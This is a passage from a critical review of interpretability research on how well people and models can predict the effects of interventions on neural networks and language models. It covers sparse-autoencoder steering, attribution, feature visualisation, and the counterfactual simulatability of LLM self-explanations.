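Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked out how such overlaps could affect the output. They imagined an ideal intervention, which changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, and compared the resulting output probabilities with those of a model whose features overlap. Their measure of mismatch is the average squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. For features of length 1, they proved that

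mismatch ≤ ½*A*² × [*B* + δ²(*d* − 1)μ]

δ is the size of the change, *d* is the number of features and μ is the average squared overlap between pairs of features. *A* measures how strongly the features can affect the output, and *B* is the disturbance that overlaps cause before anyone intervenes. In the example, δ = 4, *d* = 3 and μ = 0.25, so the last term is 16 × 2 × 0.25 = 8. This term is the total squared disturbance to the other two features, 2² + 2², and it would quadruple if δ doubled.

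The formula gives an upper limit, so it guarantees that features with little overlap cause little mismatch, but it does not show that overlapping features cause a large mismatch. It also assumes that the features affect the output through one fairly simple step, but in a real language model, many layers may follow the intervention.

To test the idea, Miller and colleagues penalised overlap while training an autoencoder with 65,536 features, placed it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and retrained the language model around it. They found 12 features that stood for male first names and took 30 arithmetic word problems about men. In each problem they switched off the feature for the man's name and inserted the feature for another name, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in about 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty. The share of correct answers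 stayed about the same.

This makes one prediction more reliable, namely that the new name will appear. The evidence that other features were disturbed less is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, in the same order, after the intervention. The share was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 with none, and the confidence intervals overlap. The two milder penalties did worse than no penalty, at 0.746 and 0.730. A second measure, of how much the mix of active features changed, was also best with the strongest penalty and worse with the milder ones than with none. The arithmetic is also a weak check because, as they acknowledged, the answer to a word problem does not depend on whether its subject is called Mike.

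A feature's label can mislead even when an intervention works smoothly. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one whose label was about aquarium capacity and fish populations. The model wrote about Aquaman, a comic-book superhero, and still reached the right answer of 624 pages. Someone who read the label beforehand would probably have expected fish, though Aquaman makes sense in hindsight because the sentence needed a person and the feature was connected with "aqua".

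### Small changes and large ones

A person who knows what a small change does might hope to predict a larger one by scaling up. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied when this works. They predicted the effect of an intervention from its attribution, which multiplies the change in each activation by the output's current sensitivity to that activation and adds up the results:

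attribution = average of Σ (change in activation × sensitivity)

A computer can calculate the sensitivities for one prompt in a single backward pass through the network, without carrying out the intervention.

In the toy network with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the sum 2*a* − *b* is 3 and the score is 5. Lowering the sum by 1 lowers the score by 3, so the attribution for lowering it by 2 is −6, which is correct. The attribution for lowering it by 6 is −18, but the score drops by only 9 because *h* stops at zero. Attribution treats the network as linear, which is accurate here only until *h* reaches zero.

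Guo and colleagues tested how well attributions predict the effects of steering in four language models, using tasks such as naming the language people speak in a given country. For small steering steps, the typical ratio of actual to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. When they increased the steps to match the highest activation observed for each feature, the predicted direction was still right in nearly all cases. At five times that size, most actual effects differed from the predicted effect by more than half its magnitude.

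Interventions may need to be large to visibly change a model's text, and scaling up from a small effect is least reliable for large interventions. The studies measure size differently, so we can't tell from Guo and colleagues' results whether Bhalla and colleagues' edits were too large for attribution to predict their effects. However, someone multiplying a small effect would clearly not expect the collapse into repetition.

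They also compared attribution with an easier way of making predictions, fitting a line to how the output varies with a feature across ordinary prompts. This can fail completely. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, but the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to the first might predict that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, when raising it on its own has no effect. Some channels in the face network are almost perfectly correlated, so someone who only observed the network could easily make this mistake.

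Guo and colleagues found that the observed line greatly exaggerated effects. For features they had chosen because the line was steep, small steering steps typically had less than 1% of the effect it implied. Choosing features for steepness favours exaggeration, but for features chosen by a different statistic, the attribution was still typically only 3% to 5% of the slope. When switching off a single feature had an effect, attribution predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the line. The line's accuracy looks worse than guessing partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The line often predicted zero for features active earlier in the prompt, because it used only a feature's activity at the last token.

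An accurate attribution shows that small interventions have regular effects. Someone who has measured the effect of one small step can predict the effect of half or double that step, even without knowing why the step has that effect. But the attribution does not make the network predictable to a person in Kimura and Tanaka's sense, because a computer has to calculate it.

### Training a language model to make the predictions

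A language model can also learn from examples to predict the effects of interventions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of a model to predict how replacing some of the original's activations affects its output. Given "Paris is the capital of", for instance, the original would normally continue with "France". The researchers took activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of", inserted them at one position and recorded whether the answer changed, perhaps to "Italy". The predictor received the sentence, the location of the change and the inserted activations, and had to state whether the answer would change and what it would be.

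When the target model was Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of it got both parts right in 64.0% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training, did so in 54.1%, and an untrained Qwen3-8B in 5.0%. Li and colleagues balanced their data so that the answer changed about half the time. A predictor that knew the target model's normal answer and always gave it would score around 50%, only slightly below Llama's 54.1%. On a separate measure of whether the answer changed, the trained Qwen and Llama predictors scored 80.2 and 73.9 out of 100. Always predicting "no change" would score about 33, so both had learned something about which interventions change the answer.

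Li and colleagues interpret the advantage of the trained copy as "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. A less striking explanation is that the copy can more easily use the activations it receives because they are already in its own format. Their results on a related task, describing features, fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, and a much larger Llama model improved when the researchers first trained it to translate between its own format and the target's. The predictor in these tests is also a copy that training has altered, rather than the target model itself.

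The trained copy could give people a useful, quick forecast in plain words, but it was wrong more than a third of the time on short factual sentences. A person who repeats its forecast has not necessarily learned anything about the target model. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with interventions when the stakes are high.

### People at the controls

The closest tests with people use generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into an image or a curve. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants a slider for each number. Participants saw the model's current output next to a target and moved the sliders until the two matched closely enough. Several of the models were autoencoders, in which the sliders control a layer in the middle of the network, so moving a slider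 directly changes an activation.

In one study, the targets were either simple shapes or curves made of a line plus a wave. Every model had five sliders. In the "ground truth" model, each slider controlled one property, such as size or horizontal position for the shapes, and slope or frequency for the curves. An ordinary autoencoder mixed these properties, and a variational autoencoder, whose training encourages better-organised internal numbers, mixed them less. For each type of target, 15 people recruited online tried all three models. The table shows the average share of targets they matched.

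| Target | Ground truth | Variational autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes | 75% | 51% | 15% |
| Curves | 83% | 63% | 34% |

Ross and colleagues found a similar gap with handwritten digits, where no ground truth model exists. People matched 73% of targets with a model that had a separate control for choosing the digit, compared with 38% with an ordinary autoencoder. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't match any digits.

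These results show that people can control some networks much better than others, but they can do so without predicting what a change will do. The screen showed a live score of how close the match was, so participants could move a slider, watch the score and reverse if it fell. Several did this when they could not work out what the sliders meant. One said it took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" at the same time.

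There is good evidence that understanding helped too. Participants who thought aloud said that when they understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. They also independently gave similar names to the sliders of the easier digit model, and people generally improved more over successive targets with the easier models. Ross and colleagues considered whether these models were easier only because they had fewer possible outputs to search through. They noted that the best digit model could reproduce a wider range of images than the runner-up, yet people did better with it.

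A stricter analysis could use the same recordings, which include the direction of every slider movement. People make their first movement on each new target before seeing the score change, so it reflects what they expect the slider to do. Counting how often that movement brings the output closer to the target would measure prediction with much less help from trial and error.

Ross and colleagues also tested participants without live feedback, showing them an output and asking whether one hidden number was low, medium or high, with examples to compare. This task hardly separated the models. For curves, people who compared against grouped examples were right 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and only 65% with the ground truth model. They could often match pictures without working out what the number did. Some meaningful numbers were also hard to infer from a picture, because a wave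 shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one. Like Paulo and colleagues' scorer, participants were working backwards from the output, so their accuracy is weak evidence of whether they could have predicted the effect of changing the number.

People did not predict the effect of changing a weight in any of these experiments, but some interventions on activations have similar effects. For example, removing a channel from the face network has the same effect as setting all of that channel's outgoing weights to zero. A test in which people predict the result of removing channels would therefore cover one kind of weight change, but not the small adjustments to many weights that further training makes. People would have no single named feature to reason from when predicting the effect of those adjustments.

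## Predicting the effect of a changed input

Asking people about a changed input is simpler than asking them about a changed weight, because they can see the difference between the two inputs. Researchers have given participants in such tests very different amounts of help. Some saw every number in the model, some saw an explanation of one of its answers, and some saw only pictures that strongly activate a single unit.

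### With the whole model in view

Slack and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for calling a model interpretable, even for a single input. People who can see the complete model must be able to work out its output for that input and tell how a small change to the input would affect the output. They gave the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learning model. The lawyer may want to check the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if one fact about the client were slightly different.

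Each of the 1,000 participants worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. They ran each model on one input and then predicted its output after one of the input values changed. The inputs were synthetic, with two, three or five values with names like *a* and *b*.

For each trained model, the researchers picked eight pairs of original and changed inputs. They chose the pairs so that half of the changes altered the answer, and "yes" and "no" were equally common before and after the change. Always saying "yes" or always saying "no" therefore works no better than guessing.

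Participants saw the decision tree as a flow chart. For the regression and the network, they filled in a form with a blank for every product and sum, but they got no new blanks when the input changed. One of the network questions shows what they could still do. With *a* = −85 and *b* = −17, the form ended with

score = 0*j* + 2*k* + 0.57*l* − 4.78

where *j*, *k* and *l* are activations, each the larger of 0 and a sum from the page before. The three sums were −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so all three activations were 0, the score was −4.78 and the answer was no. Then *a* changed to −89. This raises the earlier activations that feed into *k* and *l*, but they enter with negative weights, so both sums drop further below zero and the answer is still no. A participant who noticed this didn't need to calculate anything. (The paper describes the networks as having one hidden layer of three units,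 but this example has two.)

The researchers dropped anyone who got a simple addition wrong or said they had not fully tried, which left 930 people. The table shows how many of them were right.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

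The 499 correct answers for the network on changed inputs were the only ones that could not be distinguished from guessing. The p-value, which measures how often guessing alone would give a result at least this far from half, was 0.78 after a strict correction. The researchers had considered 28 statistical tests, so they multiplied every p-value by 28 to avoid false alarms. Without the correction, the p-value is about 0.028, which many papers would report as a positive result. The corrected confidence interval runs from 49% to 59%, so participants may have been guessing or may have done somewhat better.

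The counts Slack and colleagues published also support a more favourable reading. Suppose the network's answer changes from no to yes. A participant who makes a mistake in the first calculation gets yes, then correctly sees that the change reverses the answer, and says no. They understood the change, but the scoring marks them wrong. A fairer measure of that understanding counts participants whose answer changed if the network's did and stayed the same if it didn't. This includes everyone who was right both times and everyone who was wrong both times. For the network, that is 337 + 212 = 549 of 930 people, or 59%. Guessing would still give 50%, and with this many people the difference is far too large to be luck. The same score is 65% for the regression and 73% for the tree. People were therefore better at judging whether a changed input would change the network's answer than the 54% suggests,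 though still not good at it.

The comparison somewhat favors decision trees. Participants could walk through the flow chart again with the changed input, so the missing blanks made no difference, and their accuracy was the same on both questions. With the regression and the network, they had to reason from their earlier calculations or do new ones elsewhere. They spent much less time on the changed input than on the original, which suggests that most did not repeat the whole calculation.

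The regression and the network make a better comparison because participants used almost the same form for both. The difference between them was statistically significant on the changed input, even after the correction (p = 0.0029), but not on the original input. A likely reason is that changing one input to a regression changes the sum by that input's weight times the size of the change, whatever the other values are. In the network, the same change passes through several sums, any of which may cross zero.

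Some of the difficulty was probably arithmetic, since some participants needed more than half an hour to run a network with a handful of units. Slack and colleagues counted the operations in each calculation. They also suspected that some participants never understood the regression and network tasks. A survey error lost the data for two of the eight tree questions in one dataset, but this is too little to explain the trees' lead.

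### With an explanation in view

Most networks are far too large to show to people in full, so people have to rely on explanations. Hase and Bansal measured the explanation gain, which is the change in people's prediction accuracy when they are given explanations. A participant who gets 20 of 32 predictions right without explanations and 23 right with them has a gain of 3/32, or about 9 percentage points.

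Each participant took the same test twice, first without explanations and then with them. In the forward test, they had to rely on their memory of the examples they had studied. In the counterfactual test, they instead saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. When they took this test again, they also saw an explanation of the model's prediction for the original input.

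One target neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a person's record to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right on about 81% and 83% of test cases, respectively, so participants could have scored well by working out the correct answer themselves. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. They also chose the edits so that half changed the model's prediction.

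A program made the edits. It changed one to three entries in a person's record to other random values, and replaced up to about five words in a review with words that appear in similar contexts. Some of the resulting sentences were strange. For example, a film "rich with human events" became one "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal kept such unrealistic cases because a model will still respond to them, and they wanted to cover all of its possible behaviour.

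They tested five types of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or entries, with a weight for how much each one raised or lowered the model's score.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction would very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that ended in the opposite prediction.
- Prototype showed a stored example that the model treated as similar, and the words or entries that made it similar.
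- Composite combined all four, but showed only the last step of the Decision Boundary series.

Prototype explanations come from a network that classifies an input by its closest stored example, so the model they explain is slightly different from the one the other explanations cover.

Without explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on records. Across both types of data, they were right 69.7% of the time in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. The next table gives the gains in accuracy from explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. The reviews and records columns each combine both tests, and the test columns each combine both types of data.

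| Explanation | Reviews | Records | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

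Only LIME on records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) produced statistically significant gains. The margins of error are wide because most combinations of method and data had only a few participants, so the experiment may have missed gains from many of the other explanations. Composite, for example, could have raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by as much as 17 points or lowered it by up to 2.

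The two significant gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because with 20 comparisons and a threshold of 5%, about one would pass by chance even if no explanation helped. Multiplying the p-values by 20, as Slack and colleagues multiplied theirs by 28, would give 0.28 and 0.64. This correction is harsh, especially as the columns share data. But before any correction, the evidence that Prototype explanations help (p = 0.032) is about as strong as the evidence that people can predict a small network's response to a changed input (p = 0.028), although the papers' conclusions present the first as a success and the second as a failure.

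Nobody took the test twice without explanations as a control, so part of any gain could also come from practice or, in the forward test, from seeing the same examples again. This matters less for the overall conclusion, because if practice did help, the explanations contributed even less to these small gains.

### Why an explanation may not cover the change

The test questions show how a reasonable explanation can fail to help. In one, the model rated a review as positive, but rated it as negative after edits that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule was that the review would very probably stay positive as long as it contained "bittersweet". The rule does not cover reviews without the word. It gives a sufficient condition for a positive prediction, but the participant needed to know whether the condition was necessary.

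LIME was misleading on the same question. It gave the review a starting score of 0.91 out of 1, and each of the five words it weighted changed that score by less than 0.04 in either direction. Removing the three edited words, which were all among those five, would still leave a score above 0.8, so a participant who trusted the weights would have predicted a positive rating. After seeing explanations of various types, only 7 of 13 participants answered this question correctly.

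LIME was more useful for the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". Its weights for "funny" and "moment", plus the starting score, added up to 1.04, while "sucks" subtracted only 0.23. The edit kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so the prediction seemed likely to stay positive, and it did. Among participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, 5 of 6 predicted this correctly, compared with 3 of 6 before seeing them. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Hase and Bansal's conclusion that explanations need to make clear which features a prediction depends on and how an example resembles a new input.

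### Ratings of quality

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system had reached its prediction. LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings for both types of data. LIME averaged 4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for records, and Composite averaged 4.5 and 5.1, although Composite's gain on records was practically zero. Prototype explanations had the lowest average rating for records, at 4.2, but the largest gain in the counterfactual test, which covered both records and reviews.

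Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly with it. They estimated that when a rating rose from 4 to 5, accuracy changed by between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for reviews and between −2.6 and 5.3 for records. They found no evidence that ratings predict success, but the ranges are wide enough to allow a modest link. They also compared ratings with accuracy rather than with the gain in accuracy, so even a clear link could have meant only that people give higher ratings when the question is easy.

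Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation helps people predict the model just because those people say it is good. Schulz and colleagues found a similar problem with people's ratings of how predictable a curve was.

### With pictures of what activates a unit

In studies of image networks, people often predict the activation of a single unit instead of the network's final answer. Feature visualisation is a common way to find out what a unit responds to. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Supporters argue that the resulting picture isolates what causes the unit to respond. Photographs are more ambiguous. If a unit responds strongly to photographs of dogs, it may be responding to the eyes or to the whole face, and most photographs of dogs contain both.

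Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that people who know what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when part of an image disappears. Their test worked as follows:

1. Choose a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that recognises objects, and a photograph that activates it strongly.
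2. Cover part of the photograph with a plain square. Try every position, and keep the copy with the highest remaining activation and the copy with the lowest.
3. Show a participant both copies, next to nine reference images that activate the same unit.
4. Ask which copy activates the unit more. The instructions spoke of the image a machine would favour, so participants did not need to know anything about networks.

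For example, if a unit responds to dogs' heads, the right choice would be the copy in which the square covers the grass and not the head. Guessing between the two options would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers compared five groups. The first saw synthetic images from feature visualisation, the second saw photographs from the network's training data, and the third saw a mixture of both. The fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images. The experiments included more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowdworkers and two of the authors. The main results come from 7,350 trials with the two authors and 50 crowdworkers in each group, all of whom had passed checks on attention and effort.

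| Reference images | Correct choices by crowdworkers |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The margins of error (two standard errors) are between 3 and 5 points. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images. People who saw no reference images did significantly worse than every other group, but the four types of reference image were about equally useful, so synthetic images had no detectable advantage over ordinary photographs, even though researchers had valued them for showing causes.

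The experiment estimates something close to an explanation gain, of about 7 points. It avoids the problem of practice by comparing different people, whereas Hase and Bansal compared the same people before and after seeing explanations.

Simple rules did nearly as well as participants with reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered is correct 63% of the time. So is always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. Neither rule uses any information about the unit. Participants' choices agreed most closely with another such rule, which keeps the most eye-catching part of the photograph visible. This suggests that people relied heavily on what stood out to them, whether or not they had reference images.

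The two authors who took the test had designed it, yet they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Some questions were hard. Participants did little better than guessing for most of the 18 units, but they did very well for a few, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. They also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit.

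The results also depend on the prediction people have to make. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, participants chose between two different photographs, and photographs were more useful as references than synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that experiment online and got the same result. Photographs lost this advantage when participants chose between two copies of one photograph with different parts covered. A reference image may show what sort of scene a unit responds to without showing which part of the scene matters.

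The occlusion results generalise only to a limited extent. They come from one network, and the square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not cover exactly the part that mattered. The two copies were also the most extreme cases the researchers could find, and choosing between two randomly placed squares would probably have been harder.

### Newer visualisations in the same task

Later methods produce clearer pictures, and two groups have tested theirs with versions of the same task. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) introduced a method called MACO. On newer networks, the older method tends to fill the image with meaningless fine detail. To prevent this, MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that give large areas of light and dark to narrow ones that give fine detail. It sets the strength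 of each wave to its average in real photographs and adjusts only the wave's position.

They recruited 191 people online and kept 174, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than guessing. Each person answered 57 questions about units in the output layers of three networks, where each unit stands for a category such as broccoli or cowboy boots. One group saw images from the older method that Zimmermann and colleagues had used, two groups saw MACO images, and a control group saw none.

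The results are in log-odds, where the odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. Compared with no images, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.92, or by 0.69 when a mask hid the less important parts of each picture. If people without images were right 60% of the time, these increases would take them to about 79% and 75%.

The older method did not differ significantly from no images, but its estimated effect was similar to the one found in 2021. The reported differences imply that it raised the log-odds by about 0.26, compared with about 0.30 for the earlier rise from 60% to 67%. Both results point to a small benefit from the older images. The larger effect of MACO is new, and it remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

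It may not apply to units deeper inside a network, however. If a unit stands for broccoli, people who are shown a recognisable picture of broccoli can choose the copy in which they still see the broccoli. The word "broccoli" might have helped them just as much, and testing a group that saw only the category's name would show how much the picture adds. Fel and colleagues also moved the second square after people in a pilot did very well without any images, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2021. People found the newest of the three networks, a vision transformer, significantly harder to predict than the two convolutional ones.

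In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer adjusted each picture to make its activations throughout the network similar in distribution to those from real photographs, rather than to maximise a unit's activation. For units inside the network, they gave more weight to the activations that mattered to that unit. They tested the pictures by asking 42 people questions about ResNet50, a convolutional network, covering both units inside it and units for categories.

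| Method | Category units | Units inside the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not available |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Older method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion, another recent method, makes pictures only for categories. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for category units and 126 for units inside the network. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by 3 answers out of 42 and by 8 out of 126.

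The most surprising result is that people who used the older method were right in about 90% of cases here, compared with 67% in 2021. The questions in this test must have been much easier, or the participants much better at them. The paper reports no group that answered without pictures. Such a group might have scored 85%, which would mean that all of these methods added rather little, or 60%, which would mean that even the older one added a great deal. The results therefore support a ranking of the methods, with VITAL ahead, but not an estimate of how much any of them helps.

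Görgün and colleagues also ran a larger survey, in which 58 people rated pictures and described what they saw. VITAL again did clearly better than its competitors. This is good evidence that its pictures are easier to recognise, but the participants made no predictions about the network.

### More information and better predictions

The experiments of 2019, 2020 and 2021 used different models, participants and types of help, but some of their results were similar. Even with no explanation, people predicted the effect of a changed input somewhat better than chance. They were right 63% of the time in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test and 60% of the time in the test with covered photographs. Help added less than 10 percentage points on average in both tests.

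Giving people more information did not reliably improve their predictions. Composite explanations drew on all four of the other types but had no clear advantage over them. A mixture of synthetic images and photographs was no better than either alone. Slack and colleagues' participants had complete information about a small network but correctly predicted its output for the changed input only 54% of the time.

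Whether the information bears on the particular change seems to matter more. People can read the effect of one input directly from a regression's weight, and they predicted changes to a regression better than changes to a network, although they could run the two about equally well. Prototype explanations seemed to help only in the counterfactual test, where people could compare the explanation with the original and edited inputs. Anchor's rule about "bittersweet" described the original review well enough but didn't help once that word was removed.

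## Predicting language models from their own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and these explanations often contain a more general rule than Anchor's. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, its explanation implies that it would also say penguins can fly. Anyone can test this by asking the model about penguins.

### What an explanation implies

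Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test of what they called counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation lets people infer the target model's outputs on a variety of related inputs. The predictor reads a question and the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model would answer a follow-up question. If the explanation implies no answer, the predictor says so and the follow-up does not count.

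They scored explanations on two measures:

precision = follow-ups predicted correctly / follow-ups for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these follow-ups

Suppose a model gives the explanation "all birds can fly," and researchers test it by asking the model whether sparrows, owls, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies that the model will say yes for the four birds, but it implies nothing about bats, so the researchers exclude that question. If the model says yes for sparrows and owls but no for penguins and ostriches, precision is 2/4, or 50%. If it says yes for all four, precision is 100% even though the explanation is false, because precision measures only how well the explanation predicts the model's answers.

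One of Chen and colleagues' three ways to measure similarity divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Every pair among the four birds has the same similarity, which gives a generality of 2/3. The explanation "all eagles can fly" would imply answers only to questions about types of eagle, such as golden eagles and bald eagles. Those questions share two words out of four, so generality would be 1/2.

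Neither measure accounts for how many follow-ups are excluded because the explanation implies no answer to them. An explanation that implies an answer to only two of ten follow-ups can still score well on both measures if those two differ enough and the model answers them as expected.

### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" The other was to pick the reply to an online post that people preferred. Each model gave two kinds of explanation, step-by-step reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) and a justification after it.

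The same two models also wrote the follow-ups, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the other task. They were told to read the question and the full reply, then write a new question whose answer they could confidently guess. This produced more varied usable questions than an older program that edits a question without reading the explanation. But because different explanations were tested on different questions, a higher precision may partly reflect easier follow-ups.

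Crowdworkers who had passed an entrance exam then judged what each explanation implied, but people could interpret the same explanation differently. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people thought they could use this to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans, while others thought the explanation was irrelevant to turtles. Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and let people use general knowledge only where the explanation left a gap.

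This work is slow and expensive, so they checked whether a language model could replace the people. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Preferred replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. People didn't agree much with each other on preferred replies, but Chen and colleagues still used GPT-4 as the predictor for that task. They kept human predictors for StrategyQA. The precision results follow.

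| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, justifying afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, justifying afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to be more revealing than reasoning written after it, but the order made no clear difference. They described precision of around 80% as low for questions with two possible answers. In one failure, GPT-4 said a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, yet it answered no when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

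The experiment did not measure how well people would have done without the explanations, so we cannot tell whether 80% is low. In a separate check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Bad explanations can therefore mislead people badly, but this result does not show how much an ordinary explanation adds to the bare answer.

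How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with how precise it was (0.012), although people agreed moderately with each other about plausibility (0.388). Hase and Bansal had likewise found no evidence that highly rated explanations led to better predictions. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

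### Testing people before and after

Another benchmark from 2023, ALMANACS by Mills, Su and colleagues, did include a comparison without explanations. A language model predicted a target model's responses to unusual scenarios, on topics such as ethical reasoning, either with one of several types of explanation or with none. Averaged over all topics, no type of explanation improved its predictions. These results and Chen and colleagues' precision figures describe models that are now several generations old, so they are less useful today than the methods used to obtain them.

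Both tests used questions with a small set of answers. Chen and colleagues had pointed out that free text is harder to predict, because someone who knows that a model prioritises named people and places still can't predict the wording of its summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped people predict the summaries, but left much more room for improvement with the medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggested that the test may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. An explanation of how a model summarises can apply to any article, whereas a medical fact in one reply may have no bearing on the next.

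Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also used StrategyQA. They tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and had to guess whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up yes or no, even if they had no idea. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

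Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-ups. The other four came from systematic edits, which changed a condition, added relevant facts, replaced a key word with a related one, or replaced a word like "all" with one like "some".

| Follow-ups | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
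| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed condition | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key word | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker wording | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Predictions were 2 percentage points more accurate with explanations. Hong and Roth call this an improvement but report no significance test. With 700 independent answers in each phase, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. Comparing the same questions in both phases could narrow that margin. Practice could also account for some of the gain, because the explanations always came in the second phase.

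Confidence rose much more than accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 (between "confident" and "very confident"), but they were still wrong more than a third of the time. Explanations could therefore be harmful if people who feel surer of their predictions check the model less often.

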